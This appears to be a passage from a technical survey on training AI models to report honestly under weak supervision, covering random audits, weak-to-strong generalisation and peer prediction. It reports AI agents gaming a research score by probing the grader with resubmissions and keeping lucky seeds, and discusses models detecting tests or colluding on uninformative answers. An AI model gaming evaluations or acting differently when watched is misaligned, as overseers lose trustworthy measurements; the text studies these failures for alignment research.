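Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to this kind of system. Theorem 5.2 assumes that training rewards agreement with an evaluator. Scientist AI's training does not, but a similar ambiguity remains. The variable named "this program has no flaw" might come to stand for "a competent person would find no flaw", and a large collection of written claims would fit either meaning quite well.

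Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact about the world explains many records, including reviews, crash logs and user complaints. A variable whose meaning had shifted would explain them less simply, so training should disfavour it. This argument seems plausible for programs that people have run for years, but weaker for a flaw that has never had a visible effect. It also relies on simplicity again, so it faces the same uncertainty about how complicated an honest translation might be.

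Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing, and they specify what the rewriting of the data must achieve without supplying an algorithm for it. They acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, since a model could hold beliefs that it cannot express in language. Their answer is that safety does not require a full solution. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

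C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

An evaluation simulator follows one simple rule, "answer as people would", which produces false reassurance about the very dangers that people cannot see. Its errors are coordinated even though it has no goal, so such predictors may be too common for this argument to hold.

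### Random audits

The theorems leave more room for the practical measure of finding out the truth some of the time. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee whose decisions all go to an infallible video review after the match. If the referee earns a reward for each correct call, his best policy is to call what he thinks most likely happened, even though the linesmen may have misled him.

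Suppose a team of specialists can settle whether a program has a flaw but needs a month to do it, so the company can audit only one program in twenty. It picks programs at random after the model has answered, and ignores all the other answers in training. This divides the expected Brier loss of every report by twenty. For a model with a belief of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.0045 for the honest report, 0.005 for claiming certainty and 0.0125 for reporting 0.5. The honest report still has the lowest expected loss, and this holds for any audit rate above zero. The company needs about as many audits as before, spread over twenty times as many answers.

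It matters that the company ignores the unaudited answers. If it scored them against the reviewer's verdict to avoid wasting them, the best report would be a weighted average of the probability of a flaw and the probability that the reviewer declares one. With the original reviewer, whose verdicts alone would make 0.65 the best report, the audits would raise it only to 0.66.

With the reviewer who never notices memory errors, the result is much worse. If the model gives such an error a probability of 0.9 and expects the reviewer to declare a flaw with probability 0.02, its best report is

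0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064.

If the company wanted only a yes or a no, it would have to audit about 55 per cent of programs before "yes" became the better answer. A few correct judgments do almost nothing to encourage honest answers when they are mixed with many predictable errors, but they are enough when used alone.

The audits must also cover every kind of question, because the average penalty for a misreport is proportional to the chance of an audit given everything the model can see. If specialists audit one short program in ten but only one long program in a thousand, the average penalty for a lie about a long program is a hundredth as large. The company can correct for this by multiplying each audited score by the inverse of its audit rate, which makes the reward noisier, but it cannot correct for a rate of zero. If specialists never audit long programs, and the model can see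 how long a program is, every answer about a long program gets the same reward. If the company uses the reviewer's verdict to reward those answers instead, the model gets more reward for predicting the reviewer than for answering honestly.

Drawing lots after the model answers prevents it from predicting which programs the specialists will check, but it may still be able to distinguish training from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect tests and change their behaviour. Friedl and colleagues note a related difference from the usual theory of incentives. Bidders in an auction bid honestly because the winner receives the object, whereas a language model in use typically receives no reward for an honest answer. Audits can make honesty the best policy during training, but developers then have to rely on the model continuing to answer honestly in use.

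Audits remove the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2 between the truth and the reviewer's opinion, because some audited programs contain flaws that the reviewer would miss. But they leave an ambiguity between the truth and the specialists' opinion. If the specialists cannot find some kind of flaw in a month of work, they will declare programs with that kind of flaw clean, and a model that has learned to predict the specialists will do the same.

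## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Specialist audits are slow, and some questions have no specialists. The company could instead train the model on its ordinary reviewer's verdicts and hope that the model ends up more accurate than the reviewer. This happens surprisingly often, and researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They mostly study it by training a "student" model on labels from a smaller "teacher" model.

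### Labels as pointers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024; first released by OpenAI in 2023) explain in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* why this might work. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned, from predicting text, to recognise whether code does what its user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the trainer wants it to use, and labels that are right 75 per cent of the time may be good enough.

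To measure success, Burns and colleagues compare three accuracies: the weak teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and that of the same strong model after training on correct labels, which they call the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling 80 per cent, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

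### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues trained each teacher on correct labels for half of the data, then trained the student on the teacher's labels for the other half. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and the comparisons of answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

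| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

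Strong models nearly always outperform the weak models whose labels they were trained on, but the results for reward modelling are poor. Those results matter most because developers would like to use weak human judgements to build reward models for strong systems. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have no prominent internal representation of which answer people prefer, so training on weak labels has less existing knowledge to draw out.

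The *confidence loss* lets the student overrule its teacher. Let w be the teacher's probability that the answer is "yes", and let s be the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The student's training target is

(1 − α)·w + α·s,

where α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. If the teacher gives a flaw a probability of 0.3 but the student already thinks there is one, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, so training strengthens the student's view. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own views were presumably less worth reinforcing.

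### Why a student corrects some errors and copies others

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the student was much larger than its teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping training when its accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels. To their surprise, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

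In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse the filtering mathematically for students that learn by linear methods. In the simplest case, the student inherits whatever part of the teacher's error it can represent and filters out the rest. Two sets of teachers with the same average error can therefore produce very different students. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both sets, but the student's is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

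Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as missing every memory error, are a greater risk to the company than random ones, as with rewards from a faulty grader. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

One reason to be cautious about the good results is that GPT-4 had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may predict human mistakes easily. Burns and colleagues say that their set-up may therefore understate the risk of producing an evaluation simulator (see the previous section). They also note that the students may have met many of the test tasks in their training text, which could make the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. To check this, they used an old image classifier's labels to train models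 that had previously learned only from unlabelled images. The PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6.

More weak labels do not always produce a better student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that use the same kind of linear regression, so the student is no larger than the teacher. The student can still beat the teacher, typically when the number of teacher-labelled examples is in a middle range, large enough to provide sufficient signal but not so large that the student also learns the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models in which additional teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage over the teacher.

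The theoretical paper *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, if both the pretrained model and the weak labels are biased, training on a mixture of the two does not generally converge on the truth, however much data there is.

Another option is to have the weak model comment on the strong model's answers instead of labeling them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) does this, and trains the strong model to respond without the comments as it would with them. The comments only have to be useful and not misleading, which is easier than reaching a verdict, as a weak judge must do in debate. But a critic with no knowledge of memory errors is unlikely to point them out.

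### From easy questions to hard ones

The company had also considered training only on short, simple programs, where the reviewer is reliable. Burns and colleagues tried the equivalent in chess by training models only on easy puzzles with correct labels. The models did well on the full range of test puzzles, even when trained only on very easy ones. But on hard puzzles they did no better than the same models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

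Results were better on language questions. Large models trained on the easiest 30 per cent, as ranked by GPT-4, also did well on the rest. Neither experiment shows whether a model trained on easy questions would learn to answer honestly or to predict an evaluator's judgements, because neither included a fallible evaluator for the model to imitate.

### Nine agents search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people preferred.

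Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgements without labels, the subject of a later section
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. Each could send predictions to a server and receive a PGR score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

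Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

- **Consistency search (PGR 0.93).** The method looks inside the student for a signal that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. It trains the student mainly on examples where this signal agrees with the weak label. It then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make its answers more confident and more consistent under swapping. The final prediction combines 16 such students.
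- **Label correction (0.78).** The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines that with the student's own opinion, and trains on the result.
- **Neighbour agreement (0.75).** The method keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal picture of the data, for instance because similar examples have the same label.
- **Confident examples first (0.68).** The student trains on the labels the teacher is surest of, then more gently on everything.
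- **Learnable examples (0.62).** The method measures how much the student improves on each example during training and softens the labels of those where it improves least.

The label-correction method resembles the scoring correction for a reviewer with known error rates, except that the error rates can differ from one example to the next. Suppose the company's model puts the probability of a flaw at 0.8, but the reviewer reports none. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls only to 0.78 if the reviewer catches 30 per cent of flaws in programs of this kind and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of clean ones. It falls to 0.17 if the reviewer catches 95 per cent of flaws and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of clean programs.

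The most successful of these methods makes little use of the weak teacher. Its consistency search finds an internal signal in the student without any labels. It then uses the teacher to decide which direction means "better" and to weight and label the examples for one pass of training. This fits the view of labels as pointers, and suggests that the method would work less well if the student had no clear internal signal.

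### How well the new methods transferred

Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to checking mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

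A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of only half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's short account describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as label correction, which had scored 0.78. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the way they elicited the base model's preferences. They used a single forced choice between A and B, which produced preferences too weak to correct any labels. They suspect that better questioning would help, but have not tested this.

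### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it.
- In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models was usually right.
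- Some agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used them. Even so, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so selected their methods on the same data that produced the final score. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks.

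An August 2026 follow-up by Anthropic covered other alignment failures, including answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance. Anthropic gave its agents three to five benchmarks from different sources for each failure and kept further benchmarks out of the search. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test.

The finished methods do not need correct labels, but the search for them did, because every score from the server depended on those labels. A company with no answer key therefore could not repeat the search on its own task. It could instead run the search on old programs with known flaws and apply the winning method to new ones, but the agents' methods had mixed results when transferred between tasks.

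### Reward models and unfamiliar preferences

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, examine how well reward models trained this way transfer to other datasets. Reward models were where the original experiments had their poorest results. The study used three sets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each set, a teacher trained on half of the comparisons with their correct labels, then labelled the other half for the student. The student was tested on new examples from the same set and on the other two sets in its category. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion.

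The table gives the accuracy of the Llama models trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues propose a remedy called anchoring, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
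| Student, confidence loss | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Student, anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On HelpSteer3, the confidence loss made the student worse than its teacher, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would reject it. But on Anthropic Helpful, the student trained with the confidence loss was 6.6 points more accurate than the plainly trained student. In-distribution results can also be too encouraging. Among the Llama models trained on Anthropic Harmless, the plainly trained student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but had no advantage on another, RAIL.

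Weak labels account for only a small part of the students' gap on unfamiliar sets. Plainly trained students were on average 6.4 points behind a strong model trained on correct labels from the set being tested. But a strong model trained on correct labels from the student's own source was already 5.2 points behind, so the weak labels added only about 1.2 points. Anchoring reduced this extra loss to 0.2 points but could do little about the other 5.2.

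Some of the remaining loss may not be error, because a reward model could learn one group's preferences accurately and still score lower when tested against another group's. Human raters labelled HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and the datasets also differ in the length and style of their replies. Whether or not the loss is error, a reward model that predicts judgements well on familiar programs needs testing on the kinds of program the company will use it for.

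The study also shows that PGR can be misleading when the teacher scores almost as high as the ceiling. On one harmlessness set, a Qwen teacher scored 87.97 per cent, the ceiling was 88.05 and a student reached 89.20. The PGR was about 15, even though the student was only 1.2 points better than its teacher.

### What PGR leaves unmeasured

PGR is usually a ratio of accuracies, so it does not measure how confident the answers are. The confidence loss can therefore make a student overconfident without changing its PGR. Suppose the teacher gives each program in a group a 0.6 probability of having a flaw, and 60 per cent of them have one. If the student leans towards "flaw", the loss rounds its prediction up to 1 and sets a training target of 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9. A student that predicts 0.9 gives the same yes-or-no answers, and therefore has the same PGR, as one that predicts 0.6, but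 it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound how far a student's calibration can move from its teacher's. For yes-or-no questions, their theorem says that the two calibration errors differ by at most

√(1 − exp(−d)),

where d is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. This guarantees little unless the student copies its teacher almost exactly, since even a divergence of 0.01 allows the calibration error to differ by 0.10. In their experiments with small, old models, the larger students tended to be worse calibrated. Longer training brought their calibration closer to that of a well-calibrated teacher, but it also pulled down their accuracy. In one case the student ended up less accurate than its teacher, so a developer may have to trade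 some of the PGR for calibration.

PGR also does not measure honesty. Suppose that 40 per cent of programs have a flaw, and that the reviewer misses every memory error, catches all other flaws (70 per cent of the total) and randomly flags 20 per cent of clean programs. The reviewer is right 76 per cent of the time. A student that learns to ignore the false alarms but copies the blind spot is right 88 per cent of the time. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the student's PGR is 0.5, which is higher than the human-tuned methods achieved on the chat task. Yet it labels every program with a memory error clean, and its PGR would be the same whether it failed to detect those errors or detected them and gave the wrong label anyway.

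Finally, researchers can calculate PGR only where they have correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student. Without them, the company may be unable to tell whether training on weak labels helped at all. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, teacher labels and student, but different correct labels. The teacher's labels depend partly on a feature that the student cannot represent. In the first case, the teacher is right to use that feature, and the student does worse than the teacher, with a squared error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. In the second, the teacher uses the feature wrongly, and the student does better, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25.

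A modest number of correct labels can distinguish these cases, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the choice of weights for ten teachers depends on at most nine unknown quantities, however large the student is. The company could estimate these from a few random audits.

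## How peer prediction scores answers without the truth

*Peer prediction* scores answers without even the labels that a weak teacher would supply. Suppose the company has no reviewer it trusts and no money for audits, but can give each program to two strong models that work separately. It could then score each model's answers against the other's. Economists developed this method for product ratings, surveys and students who mark each other's essays, where nobody checks the answers.

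Rewarding respondents simply for agreeing with each other punishes anyone who has observed something unusual. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85 per cent of its customers and a bad one 45 per cent. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but should still expect the next customer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. If she earns a reward for agreeing with that customer, she does better to claim that she liked the product.

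### Scoring a report by the forecast it implies

Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each report as a forecast of someone else's. The company works out how likely each of the other model's answers is, given the report, and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. The reference is the other model's actual report. With the logarithmic rule, the score can take the form

log P(yours | mine) − log P(yours),

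where "mine" is the scored model's report and "yours" is the other model's. The second term doesn't depend on "mine", so it has no effect on the scored model's incentives. It sets the zero point: a report earns a positive score only if it made the other report easier to predict.

Suppose each model sees a flaw in half of the programs, and the two models' findings agree 80 per cent of the time. Matching reports then earn log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and differing reports earn log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. If the other model is honest, an honest model expects

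0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19.

A model that flips its answers, saying "flaw" when it sees none and the reverse, expects −0.64. One that always says "flaw" expects −0.22.

An honest report is best here because it leads the company to use the forecast the model would have made itself. The same is true for the dissatisfied customer. Her complaint leads the company to forecast a 54 per cent chance that the next customer is satisfied, which is what she believes, while praise would lead it to forecast 71 per cent.

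The argument works only if the other respondent is honest. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that no respondent gains by being dishonest while the others are honest. A scheme with this property is *incentive compatible*. The argument also requires that different observations imply different forecasts, that the company knows the probabilities, and that the respondents share them. Respondents must also value scores linearly, a condition discussed in a later section.

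### Other equilibria

The table gives one model's expected score for each combination of strategies, when the company keeps using the same probabilities.

| This model's strategy | Other model honest | Other model flips | Other model always says "flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | **0.19** | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Flips | −0.64 | **0.19** | −0.22 |
| Always says "flaw" | −0.22 | −0.22 | **0.47** |

Each column is highest where the two models do the same thing, so the table contains three equilibria. The models score the same if both flip as if both are honest, and more than twice as high if both always answer "flaw", which doesn't require reading any code.

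Experiments with people have given mixed results on how much this matters. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes an online experiment in which participants were honest more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. However, the task took little effort, and the experimenters had told participants the payoffs without mentioning that honesty was an equilibrium. In several other studies, participants reported honestly.

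Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each respondent's peer at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder, and deducting each reward from another respondent's, so that they cannot all gain at once. Kong and colleagues show that, for questions with two answers, a company that knows the probabilities can set payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. Their method works only if honest respondents give "flaw" and "no flaw" answers at different rates, because otherwise flipped answers look exactly like honest ones.

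The score of 0.47 for always saying "flaw" also depends on the company keeping its table fixed. If the company recalculated the probabilities from the reports, "flaw" would have a probability of 1 with or without the first model's report, and the score would be 0. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) generalize this in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*. They reward each respondent for the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one helps to predict the other. In the example, the mutual information between honest models' reports is 0.19, the same as their score. A respondent cannot raise this quantity by distorting its answers if it relies only on its own observation to do so.

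Two models that both flip their answers score as well as two honest ones, because their reports have just as much mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no incentive-compatible scheme that starts without knowing the probabilities can rank honesty strictly above every such relabelling. This is less serious than it sounds, because a model has to read the code to flip its answers. The flipped answers still contain the information, and the company could recover it by testing the model on a few programs whose flaws it already knows.

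### Asking for forecasts as well as answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum* (2004) does not require knowing the probabilities. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a forecast of the share of other respondents who will give each answer. The forecast earns a logarithmic score. The answer earns the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the share that another randomly chosen respondent forecast for it.

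Suppose 30 per cent of respondents say "flaw" and the chosen respondent had forecast 10 per cent. Saying "flaw" scores log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and saying "no flaw" scores log(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than forecast, even if they are in the minority. A respondent who has found a flaw should treat its own finding as evidence that such findings are more common than others think, so it expects "flaw" to be more common than forecast.

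The proof needs an unlimited number of similar respondents. Later versions work with small groups, but Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) note in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* that several of them no longer guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

### Comparing answers across many questions

Respondents don't have to forecast anything if they answer several similar questions. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme for two-answer questions, two models earn 1 point if they agree on a program that both have read. They lose 1 point if one model's answer about a second program matches the other model's answer about a third. The models don't know which program is used for the reward and which are used for the penalty.

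In the running example, honest models agree on the shared program 80 per cent of the time and on unrelated programs 50 per cent of the time, so each scores 0.3 points on average. If both always say "flaw", they gain a point for agreeing on the shared program and lose a point for agreeing on unrelated ones, so they score zero. A model that alone reports the opposite of its honest answer scores −0.3 on average, but if both models do this, each scores 0.3.

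*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends this to questions with more than two answers, using a scheme called *correlated agreement*. If one model answering "buffer overflow" makes the other more likely than usual to answer "memory error", the scheme counts those answers as agreeing. The company has to know which pairs of answers are correlated in this way, or estimate this from many questions. No combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and answering without looking scores strictly lower. Other strategies may tie with honesty, because a model may score just as well by saying "memory error" when it means "buffer overflow".

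*Carrot and Stick* (2024) applies a similar system of bonuses and penalties to comparisons, the kind of judgement developers use to train reward models. Each respondent has to compare only one pair of items. Answering honestly is an equilibrium, and it earns respondents more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, obtains a stronger guarantee. The company divides the programs into two groups and counts the combinations of answers in each. For each group it calculates

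(both say "flaw") × (both say "no flaw") − (only the first says "flaw") × (only the second says "flaw"),

and it pays the product of the two results. The formula is the determinant of a two-by-two table, so Kong calls the underlying measure *determinant-based mutual information*. With two programs in each group, honest models expect 0.3 from each group and a payment of 0.09. A model that always says "flaw" makes both products in the formula zero and earns nothing. A model that reverses a random tenth of its answers loses 36 per cent of its expected payment.

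That 36 per cent loss is the same whatever the other model does, provided the other model's answers carry some information. Honesty is therefore a *dominant* strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any alternative however the others behave. Flipping is again the exception to the loss. A model that flips all its answers changes the sign of both results, which leaves their product the same, so this scheme does not punish flipping even when the other model is honest, whereas the original score punished it with −0.64.

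All these multi-question schemes assume that the questions look alike before anyone answers them. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out that this assumption is often wrong, as when a map service asks its users about very different places in a city. A company with both old, badly written programs and new, carefully checked ones would have the same problem.

### An expert, a target and a source

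Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism needs only one question and three respondents. Two of them, the *source* and the *target*, answer the question. The third, the *expert*, forecasts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's.

In one version, the target's score is the logarithm of the probability that the second forecast gave its answer, minus the logarithm of the probability that the first forecast gave it. Suppose the expert hears the source say "flaw" and raises the probability that the target will say "flaw" from 0.5 to 0.8. The target then scores 0.47 for saying "flaw" and −0.92 for saying "no flaw". These are the same scores as in the first example, but the probabilities now come from the expert instead of a fixed table. If the source and target always say "flaw" and the expert knows it, both forecasts give "flaw" a probability of 1 and the target scores 0.

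The expert earns the logarithmic scores of both its forecasts. The source's payment depends only on the first forecast, which the source cannot influence, so the company assigns the roles of source and target at random after both have answered. The three payments add up to twice the improvement in the expert's forecast, and that improvement is largest on average when the expert, source and target are all honest.

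This version depends on the logarithmic rule. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example in which, under the Brier rule, a target expects a score of 0.088 if it reports honestly and 0.099 if it reports one of its observations as another.

In the table comparing the schemes, "best equilibrium" means that no other equilibrium gives the respondents a higher total score, although relabelling the answers can give the same total.

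| Scheme | What it assumes | Guarantee for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Original peer prediction | The company knows the probabilities and the respondents share them | Equilibrium |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Very many similar respondents with shared starting beliefs | Best equilibrium |
| Correlated agreement | At least three similar, independent questions; the company knows which answers go together | Best equilibrium, sometimes tied with other informed strategies |
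| Determinant-based mutual information | At least four similar, independent yes-or-no questions; each respondent uses one strategy throughout; no communication | Dominant, and no combination of strategies pays more |
| Expert, target and source | Three respondents with shared starting beliefs, each of whose observations helps to predict the others' | Best equilibrium |

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) observe in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* that every existing scheme assumes some knowledge of how the respondents' information is related.

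### What the schemes cannot reward

Each scheme elicits private observations that are correlated across respondents, but it cannot identify the cause of the correlation. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) makes this point about students who mark essays. Every student can notice an essay's length or spelling mistakes at a glance. If they all base their marks on spelling, they agree more often than if they had read the essays.

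Two models could do the same by saying "flaw" whenever a program's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. If half the names do, the models always agree on a shared program and agree on unrelated programs half the time. They score 0.5 points under the bonus-and-penalty scheme, compared with 0.3 for honest work. Under Kong's scheme, with four programs, they score 0.25 instead of 0.09. The guarantees in the table don't rule this out, because they hold only if each respondent has just one observation to report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that without such an assumption, no scheme can ensure that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if it has neither the truth nor the probabilities.

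A model that can predict what its peer will miss has the same incentive to report the peer's likely verdict as it had with the company's reviewer. If it detects a memory error but assigns probability 0.95 to the other model saying "no flaw", the original score, with its fixed table, gives an expected −0.85 for the honest report and 0.40 for "no flaw". Miller and colleagues describe an employee who similarly says what the boss is likely to think, and they note that no scoring function can then separate the employee's own view from the guess about the boss. They propose asking for both separately.

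An expert who also knew about the other model's blind spot would remove the penalty for honesty but would not create a reward for it. The second model says "no flaw" 95 per cent of the time whether or not there is a memory error, so the first model's discovery doesn't help anyone predict the second model's answer. The first model gets the same score for reporting the error, denying it or never looking for it. If looking takes effort, the model has an incentive not to look.

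Peer prediction rewards misconceptions that models share. If two models learned from the same textbooks that a dangerous function is safe, both will honestly call programs that use it clean. The more of their errors two models share, the better each one's answers predict the other's.

Trusted checks solve much of this, but they also make peers less necessary. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways to use occasional checks. Both score a respondent against the check when there is one. When there isn't, the first scores the respondent against a peer, while the second pays a fixed amount, much like the random audits described earlier. The second method needed fewer checks than every suitable peer scheme they knew of, and it made honesty the dominant strategy. A company that can audit every kind of program at random therefore has little reason to add peer prediction.

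### When the truth is what respondents have in common

The case for peer prediction is stronger where nobody can audit the answers. If respondents make independent errors, their answers can agree more than chance only because of the truth. Kong proves that in that case, with at least three informative respondents, the determinant scheme ranks them, on average, by how closely their answers track the truth, even though the company never learns the truth.

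Suppose half of all programs have a flaw, and three honest models are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Their expected payments are in the ratio 33 to 29 to 16. The best model earns the most even though it is judged by two less accurate models. No scheme that copies a weak evaluator's verdicts can guarantee this. But if the company replaces the second model with a copy of the third that makes identical mistakes, each copy earns more than five times as much as the best model. Language models trained on much the same text fall somewhere between these two cases, and the next section covers experiments with them.

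Prelec's forecasts can help with shared misconceptions, because people who know something unusual often also know that it is unusual. His research group calls this "meta-knowledge" on MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page. Suppose 30 per cent of reviewers find a memory error. They know that it is easy to miss, so they forecast that only 20 per cent of reviewers will say "flaw". The other 70 per cent see nothing wrong and forecast 5 per cent. The average forecast is just under 10 per cent, and the actual share is about three times that. If a company chose the answer that was more common than forecast, it would choose "flaw", although most reviewers said the opposite. Kong mentions a similar approach to signals that take little effort to obtain, such as spelling. That approach assumes that respondents who do the work know what the others believe.

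This works only if enough respondents know the right answer and can predict that the majority will get it wrong. If every reviewer misses the error, they all answer "no flaw" and predict that nearly everyone else will too, so their reports contain no sign of the error.

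## Peer prediction tested on language models

Only experiments can show whether peer prediction works on language models, because the answer depends partly on how many mistakes the models share. The classical schemes also need adapting to written answers, because they score choices from a short list. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, with its source, target and expert, to free text and tested it on models with up to 405 billion parameters.

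### Scoring a written answer

Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. For each pair, one participant acts as the source and the other as the target. The expert, a separate language model, computes the probability of the exact text that the target wrote, first from the question alone and then after reading the source's answer. The source scores

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

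This is the formula of the original peer prediction scheme, with the expert's probabilities in place of the company's table. The algorithm repeats the calculation for every pair of participants and every expert. Targets earn nothing, but participants do not know which role they have, so they have no reason to answer differently as targets. As in Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, the expert's own score is the sum of the two log-probabilities.

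The expert's prompt also contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can predict from how each tends to answer. One example asked when a rule of evidence does not apply. The expert gave the target's answer a log-probability of −309.0 from the question alone, and −325.4 when the prompt also included an answer from a participant called Eve. Eve's score was the difference, −16.4, because her answer misled the expert.

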